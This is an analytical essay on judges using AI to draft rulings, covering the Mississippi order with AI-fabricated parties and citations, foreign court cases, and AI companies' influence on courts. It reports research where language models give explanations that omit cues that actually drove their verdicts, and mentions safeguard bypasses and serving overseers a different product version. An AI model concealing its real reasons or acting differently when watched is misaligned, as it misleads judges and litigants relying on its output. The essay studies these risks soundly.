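Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that a judge had thought about a case, because they were hard to write otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge properly considers 80% of her cases. Her reasons answer the losing party's main argument in 95% of the cases she has properly considered and in 10% of the others. A losing party whose main argument gets an answer can then be about 97% confident that the judge properly considered the case.

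If software writes all the reasons, and they address the main argument 95% of the time whether or not the judge opened the file, the applicant can be only 80% confident that the judge opened it. She could have assumed that much before reading them. The reasons may be better written and more often right, but they no longer help her tell a careful judge from a careless one.

Neither a clerk's draft nor an AI draft is strong evidence of the judge's own reasoning. But a clerk's draft at least shows that a person considered the file, while an AI draft might reach an applicant without anyone having done so.

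The applicant therefore needs evidence from outside the text. LLRX lists several signs that courts and scholars have used to recognise independent judgment. One that still works well is the judge announcing the result and her main reasons aloud before anyone has drafted anything, because the applicant then hears the judge's own reasoning. In cases without a hearing, a dated note from the judge could serve the same purpose, though less vividly.

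A judge's edits to a draft are weaker evidence. In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.* (1985), a judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winning side's brief, including its spelling mistakes and its references to numbered "Facts" that weren't in the ruling. But the judge had also changed the brief in about 94 places. The appeal court concluded from these changes that the judge had at least read the brief, but it still ruled that the findings were inadequate. A court that keeps the software's first draft can count a judge's changes in the same way, though a low count proves little.

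### Justifying a result and explaining it

Someone who asks "Why did the judge reject my claim?" may want to know what legally justifies the result or how the judge reached it. The justification might be a medical report in which the applicant said he could lift heavy boxes. But perhaps the judge turned against the claim because she found him arrogant, and only afterwards noticed the report. The justification could still be sound, even though the report had nothing to do with her first reaction.

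The law mostly requires judges to justify their decisions. Scholars disagree about whether judges should also reveal what moved them, and in the United States the 1941 *Morgan* ruling usually prevents anyone from asking. Under a more modest standard of sincerity, judges should give only reasons they believe support the result, even if other things influenced them. That standard seems about right for AI drafts. The reasons can be the judge's own if she has checked them against the file and believes they justify her decision, just as she can adopt a good point from a lawyer.

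Hendrickx describes an Indian High Court judge who asked ChatGPT for a summary of case law to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. The reasons were the judge's own if he read the cases and they persuaded him that refusal was right. But if he had already decided to refuse bail and would have signed any respectable justification, it is hard to see how the reasons he signed were his own.

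A judge can test whether reasons drafted by AI are her own by asking the software for the best reasons for the opposite result. She has a view of her own if she can say what is wrong with them, but she hasn't finished deciding if both drafts seem equally convincing. Writing their own reasons used to force some judges to discover that they were still undecided, and software can partly replace that discipline if a judge has time to read the second draft.

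However, the law requires the judge to have considered the issues before deciding, as well as to justify the decision. This follows from the Canadian court's worry that copied reasons might not reflect the judge's thinking. She doesn't have to give a full history of her thoughts.

American courts are stricter with agencies, which have to give their true reasons, as Caputo explains. A judge who rejects reasons an agency gives only after its decision, but tells software to find grounds for a result she has already chosen, is holding the agency to a standard she doesn't meet. The agency could fairly complain, and that complaint would be damaging for a court whose job is to check agencies.

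### What a model's explanation is worth

When an AI model also proposes the result, the judge has good reason to ask how it reached that result. The model can give an explanation immediately, but there is growing evidence that such explanations are unreliable.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested language models that grade other systems' writing. The models ranked two summaries of the same document, one from older software that extracts sentences and one from a language model, and explained their ranking. The researchers kept the texts the same but changed the labels. Some comparisons had no labels, some had correct labels, some had swapped labels, and some had a meaningless but official-looking badge. A reliable grader would have given the same ranking and explanation each time, but the researchers found substantial rationalisation, in which verdicts and explanations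 followed the labels rather than the texts.

Tapwal and colleagues also review earlier experiments with similar results. In one, models used hidden cues to reach their answers but left the cues out of their written reasoning. In another, more advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

Grading summaries differs greatly from deciding disability claims, but a court could run the same kind of test. In a system where earlier applications are legally irrelevant, it could stamp "third application" on a random half of its old files. Suppose the software then rejected more of the stamped claims and explained each rejection by citing weak medical evidence, without mentioning the stamp. A judge who checked the medical evidence in a close case might well find the explanation reasonable and sign the ruling.

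Human judges often can't say what moved them either, as Volokh pointed out, and an unfaithful explanation can still contain a valid justification. But the applicant relies on the stated reason to plan what to do next. If the ruling cites weak medical evidence, she may spend months getting a better report and apply again. Her file will then show "fourth application", and she may lose again for the same unstated reason. Schauer's point about commitment holds only if the stated reason has some influence on the next decision.

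Changing the order in which the software works can reduce the problem. Tapwal and colleagues had models write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and locked the notes before the models used them to score and rank summaries. This made the results much less sensitive to labels. A court could have its software list the evidence for and against each condition of a benefit before proposing anything, which would also give the judge a list she can check.

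### Disclosing how the judge used AI

If readers can't tell from a ruling how the judge used AI, an obvious remedy is to require the judge to disclose it. Under Hendrickx's detailed proposal, judges would have to give "pragmatic" reasons about their own use of AI. They would disclose the system and version, the stage at which they used it and why, their prompts, the passages it wrote, how they checked those passages, and whether it changed their first view of the case. The proposal also includes "technical" reasons, which would describe how the system works in general and, where necessary, why it produced a particular output.

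European law currently requires much less. The EU's AI Act requires people to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A judge who signs an AI draft would probably qualify for the exemption. It isn't clear whether correcting only the spelling would count as review.

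Hendrickx acknowledges that a stronger duty has drawbacks. Few judges have the technical training to explain a complex model, and the available methods give only approximate explanations. A long technical passage could bury the reasons an applicant needs. Judges might end up answering for faults that belong to the company that built the system. In Brazil and Mexico, where judges already have a more demanding duty to give reasons, parties often appeal solely because they disagree with the reasoning. The extra work could also use up the time that AI saves. If the disclosures took five minutes per ruling, the benefits judge would need 250 hours a month for 3,000 rulings, and she has 100. Hendrickx leaves open whether more explanation is the right answer.

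The technical objections are the easiest to meet, because judges don't have to write the technical part. The court could publish one description of each version of its software, including test results and known faults, and each ruling could name the version used. If someone later found that a version misread a rule on disability, every affected applicant could learn of it. Hendrickx discusses a similar alternative, in which courts keep thorough records of how they chose, tested and used a system so that others can review the whole process.

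The pragmatic disclosures do not show that the judge considered the issues, a harder problem that the copying cases had already exposed. Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* reports that the Canadian court in *Cojocaru* made this point about copied passages, observing that crediting the source reveals nothing about whether the judge considered the issues in them. Chong (2022) argues in *Justice Shortchanged?* that a litigant has good reason to object to a judgment copied from the other side, whether or not the judge acknowledges the copying. If a judge writes "AI drafted paragraphs 4 to 30, and I have reviewed them carefully", the applicant has only her word that she reviewed them. In a court that issues 3,000 rulings a month, software would almost certainly write that sentence too.

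Disclosure is more useful when it includes records that a judge can't create just by signing. The best would be a dated note of her provisional view, the prompts, the first draft and her changes to it. The reasons are probably hers if the prompt contains her findings and the draft builds on them, but if the prompt contains only a case number, she would need other evidence that she had decided anything. A court could seal these records and let only appeal judges see them, though in the United States even that would probably need a new rule because of *Morgan*.

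Appeal courts could give judges a strong incentive to keep these records by refusing to defer to AI-drafted findings unless the judge can show that she settled the essential ones first. That would depart from *Anderson*, which extends deference even to findings a judge adopts word for word. But applicants would no longer have to prove that a judge didn't think. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the Crinions argued that nobody can know whether a judge really considered a case. They had the other side's Word file as evidence, which applicants challenging an AI draft may not have.

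## What happened when AI-assisted rulings were challenged

In July 2025, a federal judge blocked a Mississippi law in an order that named the wrong plaintiffs. A law clerk had used an AI tool on the draft. The state's lawyers could show the mistake without seeing that draft, because anyone with a copy of the complaint could spot it. Fifteen months after the order, its errors helped to undo the protection the judge had given to teachers and students.

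The law, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. It forbids them to "engage in" eight "divisive concepts", such as the claim that one race is inherently superior to another. It also bans courses and offices that "promote" DEI. Institutions that break the law can lose state money. Educators, students and parents sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague for anyone to know what they could still teach. James Thomas, a sociology professor with two children in public schools, feared it might cover Greek mythology and *Of Mice and Men*, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The state's lawyer dismissed such fears about history and literature as wildly unlikely.

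### An order with invented plaintiffs

Judge Henry Wingate heard the lawyers on 24 June and issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July. To get such an order, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and that they will suffer harm without the order that a later ruling could not repair. The judge must also weigh the harm to the other side and the public interest.

The order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). It cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record. It stated, without evidence, that three colleges and universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, and it misquoted the law as containing four phrases that aren't in it, including "critical race theory". The non-parties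 included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

A wrong list of plaintiffs is embarrassing but may not affect the result, whereas the other inventions were more serious. The cancelled programmes were evidence of harm, which the plaintiffs had to prove. The invented phrases mattered because whether a law is too vague depends on its actual wording.

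The state pointed out the errors on 22 July. Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version, which he dated and signed that same day although the court stamped it 20 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The new version reached the same result. A judge who has just learned that some of his evidence doesn't exist might be expected to take longer than a day to consider whether the rest is enough, though perhaps the invented facts had never mattered to him.

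The state then asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket. News From The States reported that the state expected an appeal and argued that the appeal court would need a complete record. Wingate refused on 1 August. He described the errors as clerical and relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes his view that a court has no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

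A clerical error is normally something like a wrong date or a misspelt name, not four witnesses who may not exist. Calling the error clerical gave the state no way to find out how those witnesses had got into the order. The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal ruling. The news site Mississippi Today searched for the ruling that July and could not find it, according to News From The States.

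### Wingate's explanation

Wingate eventually explained what had happened because Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October 2025 to ask whether AI had played a part. In a letter of 21 October to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, intended for Grassley, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said the resulting early draft should have gone through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but someone had posted it on the docket by mistake.

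Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had removed the order so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it in future cases, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He explained that he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in the core legal reasoning or the result.

Wingate's account of the first order is plausible. The part about review is easy to believe, since almost any review would have caught that the order named plaintiffs who weren't in the case. His account doesn't explain the second order, which came out after the state had warned him and still relied on a case that doesn't exist. He didn't mention that case in his letter, although the press had questioned it three months earlier. He also didn't say whether he had read the first draft before it reached the docket, or whether he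 had settled on his reasons before the clerk opened Perplexity. Those facts would show whether the order reflected his own judgment.

Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and staff now print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final version. Staff would have discovered that *Cousins* did not exist when they tried to print it, but they would have caught the invented declarations only by comparing the draft with the documents in the case.

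The affected parties asked for an explanation in July and got none. They learned what had happened only because a senator took an interest, which few losing parties can count on. Legislators who question judges about how they wrote particular rulings could threaten the independence of the courts, especially when a ruling blocks a law the legislators like. Grassley's questions about software were fairly harmless, but it would have been better if Wingate had answered the state's motion.

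### The injunction that followed

By the time of the letter, the restraining order had expired and Wingate had replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of a case. The appeal court later threw out this injunction, which shows far more evidence of human reasoning than the restraining order did. Wingate held a two-day hearing in August, where three witnesses testified for the plaintiffs and the state called none. In a 22-page ruling, he set out both sides' arguments, explained why he believed the witnesses, and blocked four provisions statewide.

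In the injunction, the judge adopted the analysis from his earlier restraining order in one sentence instead of repeating it. Judges often do this to save effort, but here it made the injunction depend partly on a text that had begun as an unreviewed AI-assisted draft and still contained an invented case. If he had written out his reasons again, he or a clerk would probably have looked up the authorities.

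Drafting errors can spread easily this way. Suppose the benefits court's software misstates a rule in one ruling, and the judge decides the next 50 cases by writing only "for the reasons given in the earlier case". A reviewer who checks only those 50 rulings won't find the mistake, because it is in the earlier one.

### What the appeal court decided

Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and in August 2026 the court told both sides to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case. At the hearing, one of the three judges asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether relying on false information from AI was serious. McDuff agreed that it was, but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With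 AI Errors Can't Stand*, a judge asked how the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision.

McDuff distinguishes between drafting and recommending, steps three and four on the scale. The distinction is good, but he had little evidence to support it. Nobody outside the judge's chambers knew what the clerk had asked Perplexity to do or when Wingate had made up his mind, which also made the panel's question hard to answer. A dated note of Wingate's provisional view, written before the clerk began the draft, would have helped McDuff more than any argument.

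On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to reassign the case, but imposed no sanction. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". The opinion calls the district court proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", and says Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", as Arrington reports. The majority was "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the withdrawn order to one of its motions. Without that copy, the appeal judges might have seen only the corrected version.

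Appeal courts seldom take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for deciding whether to do so. Under the first, it mainly considers whether the judge would find it hard to set aside views that the appeal court has rejected, and whether a change of judge would preserve the appearance of justice without too much wasted work. Under the second, it considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The majority found that the case met both tests.

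Some of the majority's criticisms had no obvious connection to AI and concerned mistakes a judge could make without it. Robinson reports that the majority also concluded that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and that it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the law.

An appeal court might have faulted the injunction even if no clerk had used Perplexity. The plaintiffs challenged whole provisions of the law, not particular uses of them. The state argued that they therefore had to meet the test in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, by setting out the full range of situations the provisions cover and showing that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. Wingate answered in about a paragraph that the plaintiffs had given many concrete examples and could think of no constitutional use of the provisions, and that the state hadn't offered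 adequate evidence of any. But it isn't hard to think of one, since a state can presumably stop a primary school from teaching that one race is superior to another.

He also noted the state's admission that the law on academic freedom was unsettled, and treated this as a reason to grant the injunction. But a party seeking a preliminary injunction has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, and unsettled law makes that harder. The teachers may still have deserved to win, because words like "promote" and "endorse" are vague enough to be a real problem for anyone planning a lesson. Even so, his reasoning suggests that the injunction would have been vulnerable on appeal whether a person or an AI had drafted the first order.

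The majority didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. There is no public evidence that Perplexity chose the result or the legal theory. The remark is probably sarcasm, but it merges three complaints that call for different remedies. A court can correct an invented witness by checking the record, and an appeal court can correct a misread precedent by explaining it properly. If a judge has hidden an embarrassing document, there is reason to doubt whether he should keep the case.

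Judge Catharina Haynes wrote a three-sentence concurrence that joins only the final paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. She added that it was important on remand to leave teachers free to teach students not to discriminate. All three judges therefore agreed on the result, but only two endorsed the harsh language and the ten pages of instructions.

### How the teachers lost their protection

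House Bill 1193 came back into force although no court had decided that it was constitutional. A federal court had blocked the law since July 2025, and that check on the legislature was now gone. The panel left the law's validity to the next judge. In the meantime, a professor who had taught for a year without worrying about the eight concepts has to worry about them again.

The people harmed by this didn't make the mistakes. The plaintiffs' lawyers didn't invent any witnesses, and according to Wingate they didn't oppose the state's motion to correct the order. Wingate lost a case but keeps his job. The legislature gained the most, since it can enforce its law again, partly because the court was careless.

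An appeal court could protect litigants better than this. If invented material were the only problem with an order, the judges could disregard that material and ask whether the real evidence supported the result. Here, three witnesses had testified, and the state had briefly cross-examined them. The judges could also vacate a ruling but delay the effect for a few weeks so that a new judge could decide whether to renew it. The Mississippi panel had less reason to do either, because it also thought the legal reasoning was wrong. It's therefore hard to say how much AI affected the outcome. The injunction might well have been overturned anyway, but the change of judge probably had a lot to do with the fabrications and how Wingate handled them.

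Any official or company that loses in court has a strong motive to search the ruling for signs of AI. A government department has lawyers who can compare an order with the docket line by line, and in Mississippi they needed only two days. An applicant who loses a benefit claim usually has nobody to check the ruling. Over time, careless AI drafting could lead to much closer scrutiny of rulings against the powerful than of rulings in their favour. More of the rulings against them could then be overturned on appeal, even if both kinds contain the same number of errors.

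Suppose a court issues 100 rulings against an agency and 100 against applicants, and AI has put a serious fabrication into four rulings in each group. The agency's lawyers find all four of the faulty rulings against it, while applicants find one of the four against them. The agency then gets four new chances to win and the applicants get one, although the fabrications were equally common in rulings against each side.

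### A Colombian judge who published his questions

The Mississippi appeal centred on the fabrications. In other cases involving AI use, the errors were minor or absent, and the courts had to decide whether something else was wrong.

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on whether a health insurer could charge fees for the therapy of a boy with autism. A lower court had decided for the boy. The judge upheld that decision and included in his ruling four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. He had asked, among other things, whether a child with autism is exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant claims like this one.

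Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. Its central question was whether the judge had handed the decision over to ChatGPT. The court concluded that he had not, because he had consulted ChatGPT after reasoning through the case and reaching a result. It therefore found that the boy's right to a fair process was intact. The court still set out principles for judges who use AI, including transparency and verification, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

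This seems the right question, but the court had limited means of answering it, because a judge can place the AI's answers after his own reasons in a ruling even if he read them first. The second of those questions also went beyond a request for information and came close to asking who should win. The strongest point in the judge's favour is that he published the questions, so the parties, the press and eventually the country's highest constitutional court could examine them. He would have avoided a national controversy by keeping them to himself, so a court system that wants honest disclosure has to be careful not to punish the judges who provide it.

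### An Argentine judge who left a line in

In 2025, a judge in Chubut, a province in southern Argentina, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment contained a sentence plainly addressed to the judge, offering a revised section without citations, "ready to copy and paste". The judge had evidently taken the text from an AI assistant and forgotten to delete the introduction.

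That October an appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge. It did so because a judge may not delegate the decision to software, and the appeal judges could not tell from the judgment how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own. A convicted person is entitled to reasons from the judge who tried him. The court did not find that the man was innocent, and the stray sentence had not affected the evidence.

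Courts that reviewed judgments copied from one side's lawyers generally presumed that the judge had thought about the case. The Argentine court was stricter. In Chubut, one careless line was enough to put that presumption in doubt. Such strictness is reasonable for a prison sentence, although the line proves only that the judge used AI to edit one section. He might have written every argument himself and asked the AI to tidy the text. An appeal court with access to the prompts could have checked this and perhaps avoided a second trial.

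The rule also catches carelessness more than delegation, since a judge who deletes such a line leaves no trace.

### A British judge who disclosed

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), taxpayers applied to the UK's tax tribunal to make the tax authority hand over documents. Christopher McNall, the judge who decided the application, volunteered that he had used AI in producing the decision. He had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's own secure system, to summarise the documents in the case, and had checked the summary. He had not used it for legal research.

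McNall also explained that the case suited this approach because it was a separate procedural question that he could decide on paper, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty. He applied the principle that a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge used independent judgment.

Nobody had challenged the judge's use of AI in *VP Evans*, so the decision shows how one judge thinks the work should be done, and no higher court has tested his account. It is still a useful model because it names the tool and the task and gives a reason to believe the task was safe. Readers have to trust that he did the checking. The judge in the benefits court could not honestly make the same statement, since she has two minutes for each ruling and many of her cases depend on whether she believes an applicant.

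The courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Mississippi ruling failed because it cited an invented witness, which would surely have caused trouble in Cartagena too. The Colombian and Argentine courts both asked whether the judge had handed over the decision. They reached different results mainly because the Colombian judge had published his exchange with the software, while the Argentine judge had accidentally left a fragment of his in the ruling. Neither country treated concealment as a separate ground for annulment, but whether the judge had disclosed his use of AI affected how much each appeal court was prepared to believe.

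### When suspicion counts against a ruling

In February 2026, some months before the Mississippi decision, the Fifth Circuit wrote a footnote about Judge Rodriguez that used suspicion of AI use against a ruling. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested Merlin on his own trial record, has written that he doesn't let AI draft orders he will file.

Errors in a ruling are poor evidence of AI use, because human judges and clerks make many of the same mistakes. Wingate's injunction gives two different page references for a single Supreme Court case within a few lines, and dates a 2014 appeal ruling to 1998. Tired people often mix up numbers like these, and Wingate admitted to AI use only in the earlier order, though readers who know about Perplexity will suspect software here too.

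An appeal court rarely needs to settle whether a judge used AI. If a ruling contains a false quotation, the court can correct it and decide whether the result depended on it, whoever made the mistake. If the concern is that the judge never considered the case, the court could ask for the judge's drafts and notes under seal, provided that judges have to keep them. A footnote hinting at AI use neither corrects an error nor establishes whether the judge considered the case, and the judge has no good way to answer it.

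It may also discourage judges who are open about using AI. Those who publish their experiments, as Rodriguez did, are the easiest to suspect, while a judge who secretly uses a chatbot at home attracts no attention until a fabrication turns up. Governments that lose a case could also easily raise the suspicion in every appeal. Anyone who makes the accusation should at least have to identify a specific false statement or a passage that the judge evidently didn't write, as Mississippi's lawyers could and the Argentine appeal judges did.

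## Whether a check that runs on AI stays independent

Suppose the judge in the benefits court reads each file, writes down a provisional view before she opens the software's draft, and catches every error the court plants. The rulings are her own, but an applicant could still doubt the court's independence if the agency had picked her software, could read what she typed into it, or could switch it off the week before a ruling.

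Courts have always depended on others. Legislatures set their budgets, and the marshals who enforce American federal court orders work for the Justice Department. Judges know about those pressures, but a judge may never notice that someone has shaped the AI tool she uses to find the facts and the law. If the tool leaves out relevant material, she can't make up for it by thinking carefully about the rest.

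### What an AI company can learn about a judge

A judge can discuss her doubts about a case with a clerk, who keeps them inside chambers. If she instead asks a commercial chatbot to find the weakest point in one side's argument, she reveals her doubts to the company that runs it, which may be a party in her court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Trump administration have been fighting in federal court over whether the company is a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If a judge in that dispute tested arguments on Claude, Anthropic could end up with a record of her thinking.

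Ho and Martin argue that an AI company should not be able to revise its litigation strategy after seeing a judge's prompts. The privacy settings on a personal account don't rule this out. Even if the judge stops the company from training on her chats, the company may keep them for staff to check for abuse, and it can change its terms later. Ho and Martin therefore want contracts under which the company keeps nothing.

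Such a contract may be hard to get for the strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but a court would have to negotiate an exception or use another model.

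A company that knows which customers are judges could also treat them differently. Ho and Martin recall that Uber once identified the officials who policed it and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. Suppose a family sues over a chatbot's advice to their son, and the judge tries the chatbot from her court account. If the company gives courts a more cautious version, she will see better answers than the son did. Ho and Martin would use contracts to forbid companies from giving courts a different version. A court could check compliance by asking the same questions from a few ordinary accounts and comparing the answers.

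### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Companies can influence a ruling without knowing the case exists, because their choices in building a model affect its answers. The best test of how much this matters is a proposal Judge Kevin Newsom made in a 2024 insurance case at the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

James Snell built an in-ground trampoline for a client, a child got hurt on it, and Snell's insurer refused to cover the lawsuit. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. Judge Newsom spent hours on dictionaries that disagreed about whether landscaping had to involve plants or serve a decorative purpose. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why and distrusted the feeling. So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT. It gave a broad definition that included paths and fences, and when asked directly, it answered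 that installing an in-ground trampoline could count. Google Bard's answer was that it depended on the definition. The court decided the case on another ground, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he didn't install playground equipment.

Newsom proposed that judges looking for the ordinary meaning of words consider consulting language models alongside dictionaries. The models are trained on hundreds of billions of words, much of it everyday writing, and they are cheap to use. Judges can also publish exactly what they asked, whereas they rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Newsom advised judges to ask what a word means in general, not how it applies to the case, and to try several wordings and models. In *United States v. Deleon* that September, he returned to the idea and put the same query to the models repeatedly to see how their answers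 varied, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes.

He also noted that AI companies might be litigants with a reason to tamper with their models. He doubted that a company would corrupt its product to win one case, and thought judges could reduce the risk by asking several models. He is probably right about deliberate tampering, but a company can change its model's answer without meaning to.

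In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein retested an example given by two supporters of using AI to interpret contracts. A couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. An OpenAI model had rated "second" more than 100 times as likely as "first". OpenAI then retired that model, and its recommended replacement rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second".

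The models' answers also depended on wording. In its possible answers, GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to write "first" as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but five times as likely to write "second" as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing about 18% of the time when Jennie was divorcing Mark, and 49% of the time when Mark was divorcing Jennie.

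These models are old, and a current one that reasons at length before answering would probably be more consistent. But a judge who relied on OpenAI's product would have got a different answer about who was owed millions after the company replaced it in a routine update, even though OpenAI had no stake in the marriage.

Some evidence also supports Newsom's idea. Ho and Martin cite an experiment in which language models did about as well as judges at predicting what most people take a disputed phrase to mean. But a model that is a decent guide on average could still be a poor arbiter in a particular case, because nobody outside the company can find out why it gave its answer. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objects to the undisclosed texts, the proprietary algorithms and the small group of people who fine-tune the model. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of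 Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that models are unreliable arbiters of language because private interests shape them. For example, Ho and Martin say ChatGPT uses the word "delve" so often because OpenAI used workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is much more common, to produce training data.

Newsom could fairly reply that private companies also publish dictionaries, and that their editors make choices the public never sees. But a dictionary entry from 2014 still reads the same today, and every party can look it up, while the losing side can try to reproduce a model's answers only as long as the model still exists. This gives judges another reason to keep their prompts and the model's answers.

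A company's technical choices can affect a check on the executive even more directly. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal environmental council had properly answered objections when it scrapped a set of regulations. The model found the public record, which held 88,800 comments, and in 18 minutes it read about 1,200 pages and wrote a useful memo. But it looked at only the top ten results for each search, apparently to save money. If a strong objection came eleventh, a judge who read only the memo might conclude that the council had answered every objection.

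Companies also give their models different characters. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) contrast Anthropic's aim of making Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" with OpenAI's more explicit directions about what its models should do. They also report tests by *The Washington Post* in which only two leading models gave politically neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time.

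Frazier and Reddie propose showing the same hypothetical cases to a representative panel of citizens and to each model, then favouring the model whose conclusions and reasons are closest to the panel's. This would be a strange way to choose a court's software, because courts often have to protect people the public dislikes. Frazier and Reddie accept that judges must sometimes depart from public opinion. They mainly want officials to know when a model departs from it, which would help a court whichever model it chose.

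The executive also has some influence over the character of these models. A presidential order directs federal agencies to choose models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If companies adjust their models to win those contracts and then sell the same models to courts, judges will be using software that the executive helped shape.

### When the executive can take the model away

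On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

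People disagree about the government's reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the administration was using the law to continue a feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

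Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a security measure from a punishment when they can't read the order. A Harvard Law Review blog essay also expresses doubt that existing export rules covered what the Commerce Department did.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, although a presidential order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump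 Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration still hadn't released its framework for the most advanced models, so people didn't know which models it covered. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

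Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order, so no court could have depended on it yet, but a court might well depend on a model it had used for three years. If the benefits court needed a model to produce its 3,000 rulings a month, losing it for 19 days would leave about 1,900 applicants waiting. The agency's refusals would probably stand in the meantime, so the executive would gain from a delay it had caused. But Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a court with a backup ready would have lost much less.

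Courts outside the United States were more exposed, because the order barred foreign nationals wherever they were. A judge in Brazil or England could lose an AI tool over a dispute in Washington unrelated to her cases.

The executive could also put a court at a disadvantage by giving its own agencies a model first. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election. The administration could also give early access to an agency whose decisions a court is about to review. Anthropic has already promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models for testing. A law like the one Fisher proposes, which would give the branches equally strong AI, would therefore have to cover when each branch gets it.

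The threat of losing access to AI might matter more than an actual shutdown. A judge with a salary for life is unlikely to change a ruling to keep her software. But the officials who run the courts have backlogs to clear and contracts to renew, and they might become reluctant to annoy the department that decides which models they can use.

### When the agency uses the same model

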